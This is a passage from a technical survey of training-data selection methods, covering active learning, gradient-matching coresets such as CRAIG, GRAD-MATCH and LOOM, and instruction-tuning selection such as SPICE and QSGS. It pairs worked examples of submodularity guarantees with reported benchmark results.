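Golovin and colleagues prove that this objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, and state that the cost of EC2 is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best policy. That bound relies on a general theorem that Golovin and Krause have since weakened to a squared logarithmic factor, so the guaranteed factor may be larger.

The method also assumes that the developer could identify the right group by collecting every label. In the example with one wrong label, this holds if any two hypotheses disagree on at least three labels. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that with heavier noise, some edges remain uncut even after every test. The number of copies is also a practical obstacle. If any two of 1,000 labels might be wrong, each hypothesis needs 499,500 copies. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active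 Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) restates EC2 for choosing training examples, but the near-optimality result it cites is for noise-free labels.

### Outliers and random labelling

Random labelling is hard to beat partly because it rarely wastes labels on outliers. The k-centre rule favours outliers by design. In an illustration by Yehuda and colleagues with 600 points, its first five picks were all outliers. Sener and Savarese anticipated the problem and let their exact solver ignore 0.01% of the pool, or five images out of 50,000. That fraction may be far too small for a pool collected from the web.

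It's unclear why k-centre did so well in their experiments when Bae and colleagues found it worse than random at every budget. The experiments used different networks, and Yehuda and colleagues found that k-centre worked when the features came from a network already trained on 5,000 labels. Better features may place some apparent outliers closer to the rest of their class.

Facility location is robust to a single outlier. In the pool with one garbled message, selecting that message covers little besides itself, while selecting a delivery question covers 49 messages. This robustness depends on outliers being rare, and it failed on Bai and Zhi's pool, where 30% of the images were corrupted.

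Some outliers are correctly labeled, but the model still can't learn from them. In 2021, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues tested a wide range of active-learning methods on models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, the methods failed to beat random selection. They tended to select groups of questions that the models failed to learn, such as those that required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it. Removing such questions from the pool made active learning more efficient. An uncertainty rule is especially vulnerable because the model's uncertainty about these questions stays high however many of them the developer labels.

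Removing everything unusual can also remove rare examples that matter, because a rare but important message and a garbled one can look equally isolated before anyone labels them. When Bae and colleagues made some image classes much rarer than others, k-centre generally did better than random selection, although it had done worse on balanced classes. It selects distant examples, which presumably helped it find the rare classes.

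Wrong labels cause a related problem, because coverage rules count an example's neighbours as covered even when its label is wrong. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) combines MaxHerding with a filter for suspect labels, and suggests waiting a few rounds before using the filter, which may work poorly with very few labels.

The evidence for active learning is strongest for image classification with good pretrained features and few labels, where coverage rules gained several points over random selection. It's weaker for text, where Hakimi and colleagues found no reliable gain. A developer with a new task can test whether active learning helps by also labelling a random sample of the same size and comparing models trained on each set, but this doubles the number of examples to label.

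## Matching gradients to shorten training

Even when every example in the pool has a label, a developer may want to train on fewer of them to save computation. Training changes a model's parameters in steps, and each step is computed from the sum of the examples' gradients. If a small weighted subset has nearly the same gradient sum as the whole pool, training on it takes nearly the same steps with much less computation.

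Suppose a model has one parameter, and three training examples have gradients 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 6. The developer can keep only the second example, give it a weight of 3, and still get 6. Real models have millions of parameters or more, and finding the best subset is then NP-hard.

### CRAIG: from gradient error to facility location

*Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2019) introduced the CRAIG method, which replaces the gradient error with an upper bound that greedy selection can handle.

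Let g_i be the gradient of example i. Assign every pool example i to some selected example s(i), and give each selected example j a weight w_j equal to the number of examples assigned to it. The error in the gradient sum is then

Σ g_i − Σ w_j g_j = Σ (g_i − g_s(i)),

where the second sum runs over the selected examples and the others run over the pool. By the triangle inequality, the length of this error is at most the sum of the lengths ‖g_i − g_s(i)‖. That sum is smallest when each example goes to the selected example with the most similar gradient, so

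error ≤ L(S) = Σ over i in the pool of (min over j in S of ‖g_i − g_j‖).

If D is the largest distance between any two gradients and n is the size of the pool, then nD − L(S) is the facility location function with similarity D − ‖g_i − g_j‖. This function is monotone and submodular, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee applies.

The guarantee applies to how much the bound falls from nD, so greedy selection may leave it at 37% of nD even if the best selection brings it almost to zero. The bound can also be much larger than the error. In the case with gradients 1, 2 and 3, keeping the second example gives L(S) = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, although the error is zero because the two differences cancel.

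For logistic regression and similar models, the distance between the gradients of two examples with the same label is at most a constant times the distance between their features. CRAIG can therefore select examples once, before training, by running facility location within each class. Its objective is nearly the same as the one Wei, Iyer and Bilmes derived for nearest-neighbour classifiers, except that it uses distances instead of squared distances.

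Mirzasoleiman and colleagues tested gradient matching on a dataset of 581,012 examples, using half for training. Logistic regression trained on a selected 10% of the training examples reached about the same loss and test error as with all of them, 2.5 to 4.5 times faster depending on the training algorithm. Training on a random 10% did not reduce the training loss as much.

### What CRAIG's convergence result assumes

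The convergence result requires a *strongly convex* loss, which curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction and so has a single minimum. It also requires the subset's gradient error to stay below ε at every parameter value that training could reach. If the gradients also change smoothly and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, training on the subset ends within 2ε/μ of the parameters that minimize the loss on the full pool. Training on the subset takes about as many passes over the subset as ordinary training takes over the pool.

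That distance can be large. In their logistic regression, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues added a penalty on large parameters with a strength of 10⁻⁵ per example. If all the curvature came from this penalty, the guaranteed distance would be 200,000 times the average gradient error per example. The data usually add curvature, but the theorem requires a lower bound on the curvature in every direction.

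Deep networks have a non-convex loss, and the distance between two examples' gradients no longer has a useful fixed bound in terms of their features. CRAIG instead estimates this distance from the gradient at the last layer, which for a typical classifier is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. This takes little more than a forward pass (computing the model's predictions), but the estimate is valid only for the current parameters.

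Suppose the shop trains a network to recognise refund requests, and at the start it gives two such requests a 50% probability each. Their last-layer gradients both have size 0.5 and look identical, so CRAIG may keep one request with a weight of 2. Later, the network gives the selected request 99% and the other, which is oddly worded, only 30%. The two gradients now have sizes 0.01 and 0.70, which add up to 0.71, but the selected request, with its weight of 2, contributes only 0.02, so the network has almost stopped learning from the kind of request it still gets wrong.

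CRAIG therefore has to select again as training proceeds. On CIFAR-10, its early selections contained many similar images, while later ones included more of the harder images, such as those showing only part of an object. Each new selection has the greedy guarantee for the current gradients, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover the sequence of selections. *Towards Sustainable Learning* (2023) describes a follow-up method that approximates the loss by a series of quadratic functions and selects new subsets for each. The paper reports that the method trains deep networks 1.7 to 2.5 times faster with minimal loss in performance.

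### GRAD-MATCH: fitting the gradient directly

CRAIG's bound does not account for errors that cancel, so CRAIG may select more examples than necessary. *GRAD-MATCH* (Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) minimises the gradient error directly, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared example weights. The target can be the gradient of the training pool or of a separate validation set.

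The algorithm is *orthogonal matching pursuit*. In each round, it adds the example whose gradient best aligns with the part of the target not yet explained, then refits the weights of all the selected examples. This is faster than computing every candidate's exact marginal gain, which would require refitting the weights once per candidate.

The paper also shows that, for a convex loss, the gap between the best loss reached in T steps and the minimum is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T, plus a constant times the average gradient error at the parameters visited during training. Unlike CRAIG's theorem, this bound does not require one subset to match the gradient everywhere.

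When the gradient is fitted directly, the objective remains monotone but is no longer submodular, because two gradients together can improve the fit by more than the sum of their separate improvements.

### How two gradients lower the submodularity ratio

Suppose two examples have gradients u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3). Their components for the first parameter are small and equal, while those for the second are larger and opposite. Their sum is (2, 0), which has a squared length of 4.

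The best weight for u alone is 0.2, which gives (0.2, 0.6) and leaves a squared error of 3.6. Either u or v alone removes only 10% of the squared error, but using both with a weight of 1 each removes all of it.

The *submodularity ratio* measures how far an objective can depart from diminishing returns in this way. Take a set L that is already selected and a set T of up to k further items, and compare the sum of their separate gains with their joint gain:

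γ = min Σ [f(L + x) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ T) − f(L)],

where the sum runs over the items x in T, and the minimum runs over all such L and T with a positive joint gain. For u and v, it is (10% + 10%)/100% = 0.2.

Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced the ratio in 2011 and proved that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the maximum, which is the usual 63% when γ = 1. The classical proof still works, except that the gains from adding each of the best selection's k items individually now sum to at least γ times the gap to the maximum. The largest gain in each round therefore closes at least γ/k of that gap.

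The table shows what happens when the gradients are (1, a) and (1, −a) and the target is their sum:

| a | Correlation of the two gradients | Error removed by either alone | Ratio γ | Greedy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 63% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 20% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 10% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 | −0.98 | 1% | 0.02 | 2% |

Gradients that point in nearly the same direction cause the same problem if weights can be negative. For example, (1, 3) and (−1, 3) add up to the target (2, 0) when given weights of 1 and −1. The negative weight would train the model to do worse on the second example.

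With only two gradients and a budget of two, greedy selection still selects both, but it can fail when there is a third. For example, if the model has another parameter, the gradients could be u = (1, 3, 0) and v = (1, −3, 0), with a validation gradient of (2, 0, 0) as the target. A third example with gradient (2, 0, 5) removes 14% of the error on its own, so greedy selection takes it first. Adding u or v then brings the total to 21%, whereas selecting u and v would remove 100%.

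Killamsetty and colleagues prove that GRAD-MATCH's ratio is at least λ/(λ + k g²), where k is the budget and g is the length of the longest gradient. With a budget of 500, gradients of length at most 1, and λ = 0.5 (the value they used), this bound on the ratio is about 0.001, so the guarantee is about 0.1% of the maximum. A larger λ improves the guarantee by penalizing the weights needed to fit the target, and in their experiments large values also made the trained model worse.

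### GLISTER and SELCON: selecting by validation loss

Matching the training gradient is useful only if following it improves the model. *GLISTER* (Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) instead selects examples to maximize the log-likelihood of a validation set after the model takes one gradient step on them. This avoids training a model on every candidate subset, but the effect of one step may be a poor predictor of the effect of many.

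The paper states that this objective is monotone and submodular for several losses, including logistic loss. For squared loss, it is submodular but not monotone. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural classifiers and language models, it is only *weakly submodular*, meaning the ratio γ is above zero but may be below 1, so the bound is 1 − e^(−γ) instead of the usual 63%.

Conflicting examples can break these properties even for logistic loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0, and one validation example. A correctly labelled copy of that example would move the parameter to 1, and a mislabelled copy would move it to −1. On its own, the correct copy raises the log-likelihood by 0.38, while the mislabelled copy lowers it by 0.62, so the objective isn't monotone. If the mislabelled copy is already selected, adding the correct copy moves the parameter back to 0 and raises the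 log-likelihood by 0.62. This is more than the 0.38 it adds on its own, so the objective isn't submodular either.

GLISTER also takes a shortcut that makes it more like top-k selection. It scores each candidate by how well its gradient aligns with the validation gradient, and for small networks it updates the scores only about once every 33 picks. Between updates the objective is modular, so GLISTER can select several near-copies of one useful example.

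*Training Data Subset Selection for Regression with Controlled Generalization Error* (Sivasubramanian, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) introduces SELCON, a method for models that predict numbers. SELCON selects examples that a model can fit with low training loss while keeping its validation error under a limit. Its objective is monotone and satisfies a stricter version of weak submodularity, in which an item's gain can grow by at most a factor of 1/α as the selected set grows. The greedy theorem doesn't apply because SELCON minimises this objective for a fixed number of examples, k. Instead, it repeatedly replaces the objective with a modular upper bound and keeps the k examples with the lowest scores.

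The method has its own guarantee, but the conditions are demanding. Suppose a linear model has features of length at most 1, targets that all have the same size, and a single validation limit with a penalty of 1. Proving α ≥ 0.9 with the theorem then requires a penalty of strength 640 on large parameters. With that penalty, a model fitted to one example with a feature of 1 and a target of 1 would predict about 0.002 for that example.

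The experiments suggest that much of SELCON's performance comes from its validation limit. Training on a random subset with the same limit was faster and often did about as well, though SELCON was better by a statistically significant margin in most cases. Random selection with the limit also gave better predictions than CRAIG and GLISTER, which had no such limit.

### Leave-one-out matching

In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (October 2026), Chen, Luo and colleagues apply gradient matching to fine-tuning language models. At each training step, they draw a batch of 128 examples, compute all their gradients, and update the model on a weighted selection of 64.

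The paper identifies two problems with using the batch's own average gradient as the target. First, a perfect match only reproduces the update from the whole batch, which the developer could already make. Second, each example's own gradient is part of the target. If an example in a batch of 128 has a gradient of length 10 at right angles to all the others, its inner product with the average is still 100/128, or about 0.8. The objective therefore rewards noisy examples for matching their own contribution to the average.

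Their method, *LOOM*, compares each example with the average gradient of the other 127, which gives the example in this illustration a score of zero. It then selects greedily to maximise

G(S) = cᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ c.

Here c lists the selected examples' inner products with their leave-one-out averages, K contains the inner products between the selected gradients, I is the identity matrix, and λ penalizes large weights. The inverse accounts for overlap, so the value of two similar gradients together is less than the sum of their separate values.

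Average scores over four tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Training steps per hour, relative to full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch of 128 | 54.2 | 68.5 | 1.00 |
| Random 64 | 52.6 | 66.8 | 1.74 |
| CRAIG | 53.4 | 67.7 | — |
| GRAD-MATCH | 53.7 | 68.1 | 0.95 |
| LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 | 0.95 |

The speeds are for Llama-3.1-8B. When Chen and colleagues put each example back into its own target and changed nothing else, LOOM's score on that model fell from 56.5 to 53.7. The gain therefore came mainly from the choice of objective.

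They also gave 20% of the training examples the wrong responses. These examples made up 27.5% of GRAD-MATCH's selections and 3.6% of LOOM's. But LOOM can also discard good examples that are unusual. When the training sets for all four tests were pooled, mathematics problems made up only 5% of the data, and LOOM scored lower on mathematics than full-batch training. Comparing each example only with others from the same source fixed this.

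### A 7% guarantee and a 99.99% result

The greedy guarantee for LOOM depends on the eigenvalues of K + λI, which measure how strongly the gradients span different directions. For a budget of b, the ratio is at least

(smallest eigenvalue for any 2b examples) / (largest eigenvalue for any b + 1 examples).

For u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) with λ = 0, the eigenvalues are 2 and 18, so the bound is 2/18, or about 0.11. When the target is u + v, the true ratio is 0.2. The bound is lower because it uses only the inner products between the gradients and must hold for every possible target.

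Chen and colleagues compared greedy selection with the true maximum on 40 artificial batches. Each batch had 14 examples and a budget of 7, which allows 3,432 selections, few enough to check every one. The worst-case guarantee was about 7% of the maximum, but greedy selection reached 99.99% on average and never less than 99.6%.

This shows that the guarantee was far too pessimistic for these batches, but greedy selection may not do as well on real ones. Each artificial gradient was a shared signal plus independent random noise, in a model with 2,048 parameters. Independent noise vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so strongly conflicting pairs like u and v are very unlikely. For gradients generated this way, the best selection on average is the examples with the most signal relative to their noise, which greedy selection can easily find.

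Checking a real batch this way is impossible, since there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 examples from 128. The per-run bound for submodular objectives is also little help, because the sum of the remaining gains has to be divided by γ. But G is monotone, so no selection of 64 can have a higher value than the whole batch with the best weights. If the greedy selection's value is close to that of the whole batch, it must also be close to that of the best selection.

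Chen and colleagues report a related comparison on real batches. They estimated the ideal update from 4,096 other examples and measured each method's squared error relative to ordinary full-batch training. LOOM's error was 0.61 with 64 examples and 0.55 when it reweighted all 128. The average test scores were 56.5 and 56.6, respectively, so there was little to gain from a better selection algorithm.

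A better value of the objective can also give a worse model. Allowing negative weights reduced the gradient error from 0.61 to 0.58 but lowered the average score by 1.5 points. A leave-one-out version of facility location, which has the full 63% guarantee, scored 55.5, a point below LOOM.

### Random subsets at equal training cost

Choosing a random subset takes almost no time, so a fair comparison has to count the time other methods spend on selection. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as long as a forward pass, according to Killamsetty and colleagues. Training on an example therefore takes about as long as three forward passes.

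Suppose CRAIG selects a new 10% of the pool for every pass of training. Count a forward pass on one example as 1 unit of compute and training on it as 3. CRAIG runs a forward pass over the whole pool and then trains on a tenth of it, which takes 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 units per pool example. Training on a random 10% takes 0.3. When Mirzasoleiman and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, CRAIG beat random subsets with the same number of backward passes. In the same amount of time, the network could have trained on more than four times as many randomly selected examples.

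Selecting a new subset every 20 passes, as GRAD-MATCH does, reduces the overhead to about 17%. But the model then trains on the same examples for 20 passes, which *KAKURENBO* (2023) criticises for limiting what the model can learn between selections. Drawing a new random 10% for each pass would cover about 88% of the pool over those 20 passes.

Including selection time, GRAD-MATCH's best version trained networks three times faster than full training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on ImageNet. It consistently beat both random subsets and full training stopped after the same amount of time. The comparison with shortened full training is fair only if the shortened run also lowers its learning rate (the size of its steps) on a shorter schedule. Under the usual 300-pass schedule, a run that stops after 90 passes still has 79% of its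 initial learning rate.

This version selected whole mini-batches (the small groups of examples used for each training step) instead of individual examples, and it spent the first half of its training computation on the full pool.

A broader comparison was less favourable to selection. In *DeepCore*, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested many methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They concluded that random selection "is still a strong baseline", although some methods did better in particular settings. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) then reported the failure of a less compute-intensive approach, which matched last-layer gradients within each mini-batch to avoid some of the backward passes.

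These mixed results fit the survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), which points out that gradient matching only approximates the direction of the training updates, so any gains on new data are indirect and depend on how well matching the training gradient closely predicts validation performance. Greedy facility location clearly beat random selection in Bai and Zhi's image experiments, but their image features were fixed, so they didn't have to reselect data as the gradients changed.

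The language-model fine-tuning results in the table above compare methods after the same number of steps. Random selection could take about 183 steps in the time LOOM takes for 100, so its scores there understate what it could achieve in the same time. Full-batch training is a better baseline because it takes nearly as long per step as LOOM. LOOM reached the full-batch run's final score in 60% of the time, while GRAD-MATCH was slower than full-batch training and ended with a lower score. UDS reached the full-batch score fastest, in 51% of the time, but its final score was half a point below LOOM's. UDS doesn't match gradients; it uses the model's outputs to choose useful and varied examples and computes gradients only for those.

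## Choosing instruction-tuning examples for language models

After pretraining, a language model has learned only to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on pairs of an instruction and a suitable response. Public collections hold millions of these pairs, from mathematics problems to casual chat, and their quality varies a lot.

Gradient matching selects examples whose gradients add up to a target. Several methods for instruction tuning instead select examples whose gradients point in different directions, on the theory that two examples teach the model the same thing if they push the parameters the same way.

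### The log-determinant objective

Suppose first that a model's output is linear in its parameters, and that the developer starts out equally uncertain about the parameters in every direction. Each example then works like a noisy measurement of the parameters along one direction, g. After the examples in S, the developer's certainty is

M(S) = I + α Σ g_i g_iᵀ,

where the identity matrix I stands for the initial uncertainty and α is a positive number that sets how much one example reveals. The determinant of M(S) is the product of the certainties along its principal directions, so the objective

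F(S) = log det M(S)

adds up their logarithms. In the linear model, F is twice the information that the examples give about the parameters. For a language model, g_i is the gradient of example i's loss at the current parameters, and F is only an approximation.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, prove that this objective has diminishing returns. By a standard identity for determinants, adding an example with gradient g raises it by

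log(1 + α gᵀ M(S)⁻¹ g).

The expression gᵀ M(S)⁻¹ g is the uncertainty that remains in the direction of g. Adding examples to S never increases this uncertainty, so the gain never increases either. The uncertainty is also never negative, and the empty selection has value log det I = 0. The objective is therefore monotone and submodular, and greedy selection has the 63% guarantee.

For two gradients of length 1, with α = 1, the values are:

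| Second gradient | Determinant | F for the pair | Gain from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the first | 3 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Perpendicular | 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Opposite direction | 3 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

The first gradient alone gives log 2, or 0.69, and a second gradient perpendicular to it adds the same amount. In general, the determinant is 4 − p², where p is the inner product of the two gradients. Because p is squared, a second gradient exactly opposite to the first adds no more than a copy of the first would.

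The objective depends on each gradient's length as well as its direction. A single gradient of length 3 gives log 10, or 2.30, while three perpendicular gradients of length 1 together give only log 8, or 2.08. The objective therefore favours examples that the model currently predicts badly, which may be instructive or may just have wrong answers.

### FisherSFT: features in place of gradients

A language model's full gradient is very large, so *FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last layer, which turns a list of d features into a score for each of the L tokens in the vocabulary. Even this layer's information matrix has dL rows, or 100 million for d = 1,000 and L = 100,000. The paper derives a lower bound on the matrix's log-determinant that needs only the features, and then maximises log det(I + Σ x xᵀ), where x runs over the feature vectors of all the tokens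 in the selected texts. The matrix I + Σ x xᵀ has only d rows, or 1,000 in this example.

The derivation assumes that every change to the last layer's weights affects the token probabilities at least a little. This is never strictly true, because raising all the scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the bound makes sense only if such changes are excluded. A more practical limitation is that the simplified objective doesn't use the probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish texts that the model already predicts well from texts that it doesn't.

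Deb and colleagues also prove that the prediction error falls in proportion to dL/√n for n selected texts. With the sizes above and a million texts, that expression is still 100,000, so the result shows how fast the error falls but gives no useful estimate of its size. The proof covers only a linear model with fixed features, but in practice they train the whole network on the selected texts. In their experiments on synthetic data and small GPT models, the method had lower prediction errors than the alternatives.

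### SPICE: what shrinks the gains

Chang and colleagues noticed that the gains of greedy log-determinant selection shrink quickly, to half the first gain within 10 to 30 picks. To explain this, they split each gain into the example's standalone gain, log(1 + α‖g_x‖²), and a loss due to the examples already selected. They prove that the loss is at most

C α² Σ (g_x · g_y)² / (1 + α‖g_x‖²),

where the sum runs over the selected examples y. The constant C exists only while the selected gradients are fairly small in total, and in tests on 512 instruction-tuning examples the loss exceeded the bound about 10% of the time.

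Dividing the largest possible loss by the standalone gain gives an upper limit on the curvature. Smaller inner products therefore mean lower curvature and a better guarantee. On the 512 examples, split into three groups, the measured curvature was between 0.03 and 0.09, so greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 95% of the maximum.

This low curvature is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the shrinking gains. At a curvature of 0.09, every example keeps at least 91% of its standalone gain whatever else is selected, so overlap can't cut gains in half. Unless the two measurements used different data or a different α, most of the drop must have another cause. The most likely cause is that greedy selection picks the examples with the longest gradients first.

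### The conflict penalty

SPICE changes the greedy rule. In each round it adds the example with the highest

gain − λ × max(0, −cosine between g_x and the mean gradient of the selection).

The penalty applies only to examples whose gradients oppose the selection, and λ is 0.1 in the main experiments. Suppose α = 1 and the selection contains one gradient of length 1. A copy of that gradient then scores 0.41, its opposite scores 0.31, and a perpendicular gradient of the same length scores 0.69.

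The curvature bound doesn't justify penalizing only opposed gradients, because the bound squares the inner products, so aligned and opposed gradients raise it equally. A better reason for the penalty is that opposed gradients partly cancel in a training step, which the log-determinant doesn't account for.

Chang and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.79 between conflict and marginal gain. But in their appendix, they define the conflict score for this test as the plain cosine, without the minus sign. If that is what they computed, the aligned examples tended to have the smaller gains, as one would expect from redundancy.

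The penalised score has no guarantee of its own, because it is not the marginal gain of any objective. An objective's marginal gains have the same total whatever order the examples are added in, but the total penalty depends on the order. For example, suppose the gradients are a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 0) and c = (0, 1). In the order a, b, c, the total penalty is λ. All of it comes from b, which points opposite to a, and c adds no penalty because a and b average to zero. In the order c, a, b, the total is only 0.71λ.

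A weaker guarantee holds for the log-determinant alone. The penalty is never more than λ, so each pick's gain is within λ of the largest available. Repeating the greedy proof with this shortfall shows that 12 picks with λ = 0.1 reach at least 65% of the maximum, minus 0.78. If the pool contains 12 perpendicular gradients of length 1 and α = 1, the maximum is 8.3 and the guarantee is 4.6, or 55% of the maximum. If the best 12 examples add only 0.1 each, the guarantee is zero.

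Even this covers only a small part of the process, because SPICE picks 12 examples from a group of 120 and then starts afresh with the next group. A collection of 97,495 examples therefore involves more than 800 separate selections, and near-copies in different groups don't count as overlap. To save computation, SPICE also approximates the information matrix by its diagonal, which depends only on the squares of the gradients' entries. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the squares of their entries are identical, so the approximation treats one as a copy of the other.

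### SPICE with 10% of the data

Chang and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to select from those 97,495 examples of mathematics, code and general instructions. They then fine-tuned larger models on the selections. The average scores over eight benchmarks were:

| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| All examples | 56.4 | 30.8 |
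| Random 10% | 55.5 | 30.1 |
| 10% by log-determinant alone | 55.9 | 30.3 |
| 10% by SPICE | 58.0 | 31.1 |

Selecting examples by the log-determinant alone, which has the full guarantee, barely beat random selection. SPICE did better on both models, although it shared 64% of its examples with the log-determinant selection. About half of SPICE's 2.5-point lead over random selection on Qwen2-7B comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. SPICE scored 38.6 on IFEval and random selection scored 28.3. On the other seven benchmarks, SPICE averaged 60.8 and random selection averaged 59.3.

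### QSGS: relevance minus redundancy

The log-determinant does not depend on what the model will be used for. A developer who wants a particular skill and has a few examples of it can look for training examples that resemble them. LESS, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues published in 2024, does this with gradients. It first trains the model briefly on a random sample and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it compares the gradient of every pool example with those of the target examples, using compressed gradients to save memory. It then keeps the k examples whose gradients align best.

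LESS gives each example a fixed score, so near-copies of a good example all rank highly. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, propose a method, QSGS, that subtracts a penalty for similar pairs:

f(S) = Σ R(x) − λ Σ w(x, y).

In this *graph-cut* objective, R(x) is the relevance of x to the target examples, and w(x, y) measures how similar the gradients of x and y are. The second sum counts each pair twice, once in each order.

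Suppose A and A′ are near-copies with a relevance of 5 each, and B has a relevance of 4. The penalty is 3 points for selecting both copies and 0.5 for selecting B with either of them. Top-k selection takes A and A′, for a value of 7. Greedy selection takes A and then B, which adds 3.5 where A′ would add 2, for a value of 8.5.

This objective is submodular but not monotone, like the similar one that Böther and colleagues used for web-scale selection. Each selected example y lowers the gain of x by the nonnegative amount 2λw(x, y), and enough of these reductions can make the gain negative. Zhao and colleagues run plain greedy selection without adding a constant to prevent this, and they state that they claim no guarantee for it.

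Switching to random greedy might not provide a guarantee either. Its 37% guarantee requires an objective that is never negative, and this objective can fall below zero for large selections because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of examples.

After the greedy selection, QSGS adds at most ten examples written by the model itself, chosen to cover target gradient directions that the selected examples do not.

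### Results on 0.5% of the pool

The pool had about 270,000 examples, and the budget was 0.5% of it, or 1,350. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the scores were:

| Model | All data | Random | LESS | QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 57.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.4 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.3 |

Zhao and colleagues also tested each model on reasoning problems and on questions in nine languages. QSGS beat LESS in all nine combinations of model and test, by 1.6 points on average. Mistral-7B came within 0.2 points of its full-data score or exceeded it on every test, but on MMLU, Llama-2-7B closed less than half of the gap between random selection and full-data training.

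With larger budgets, the lead over LESS shrank. For Llama-2-7B on MMLU:

| Budget | Random | LESS | QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, which wastes a larger share of a small budget. That fits the comparison with LESS, but QSGS's lead over random selection grew with the budget, from 2.9 points to 4.6, so QSGS wasn't most useful at the smallest budget. LESS was unusually weak there, and BM25, a plain keyword search, beat it by 1.4 points on MMLU.

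The graph cut accounts for only part of the gain. With the same gradient features, top-k selection scored 45.9, greedy selection on the graph cut scored 47.4, and the full method with its synthetic examples scored 47.9.

### Why facility location did worse than top-k

Zhao and colleagues also tried facility location on the same features, but it did worse than top-k selection. Their version covers the target examples instead of the pool, and after about ten picks every target had a close match. Every remaining candidate then had a gain of nearly zero, so the other 1,340 or so picks were effectively random.

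This objective is monotone and submodular. Greedy selection came very close to its maximum, but any selection containing the first ten examples would have done so too. The graph cut continued to give candidates different scores because relevance adds up over all the selected examples. It led to a better model, although greedy selection has no guarantee for it.

### Larger pools can make selection worse

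Elaborate selection may not help on large, varied collections. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) selected 10,000 examples with each of several methods and compared each method with five random selections. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one point, and none of the differences was statistically significant, though five random runs are too few to detect modest gains reliably.

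Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, then varied the size of the pool. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from 200,000 examples and then from 5.8 million, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. Average scores were:

| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
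| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, NV embedding model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, GTR embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The smaller pool was a random part of the larger one. Choosing the 10,000 highest-loss examples from the larger pool therefore gives a set with even higher losses, but the model trained on that set did 3.8 points worse. The same happened with the difficulty score, for which Ivison and colleagues used the same scoring model on both pools. When a surrogate objective is bad, maximizing it over a larger pool selects more examples that it wrongly favors.

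RDS+, the best method in both pools, represents each example by a weighted average of the model's hidden states and compares these averages with those for the target examples. It then goes through the targets in turn, adding the most similar remaining example for each, until the budget runs out. This spreads the selection over the targets, but it can still pick several near-copies for the same target.

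Whether this is worth the computation depends on how many examples the developer selects. Scoring an example takes only a forward pass, while Ivison and colleagues train on each selected example twice, so scoring 5.8 million examples takes about as much computation as training on 970,000 of similar length. A developer who wants only 10,000 examples could instead use that computation to train on nearly a million random ones. When Ivison and colleagues selected hundreds of thousands to millions of examples for several tasks at once, RDS+ beat random selection by two points on average with less total computation.

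None of the tested methods greedily maximises a submodular objective, so these results give more reason to doubt relevance and difficulty scores than to doubt selecting for diversity.

### Choosing the mixture before the examples

Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) argue in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* that how many examples to take from each domain, such as mathematics, code or dialogue, matters more than which examples to take. They fine-tune the model on trial subsets that mix eight domains in different proportions, then fit a function that predicts a selection's value. They use a greedy search on the predictions to set the number of examples for each domain, and fill each quota with the highest-scoring examples.

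They selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 50,000 and measured how much training reduced the loss of Qwen3-8B on new examples, as a share of the original loss:

| Training data | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Learned mixture, then top scores | 0.694 |
| Equal numbers per domain, then top scores | 0.666 |
| Top scores overall | 0.603 |
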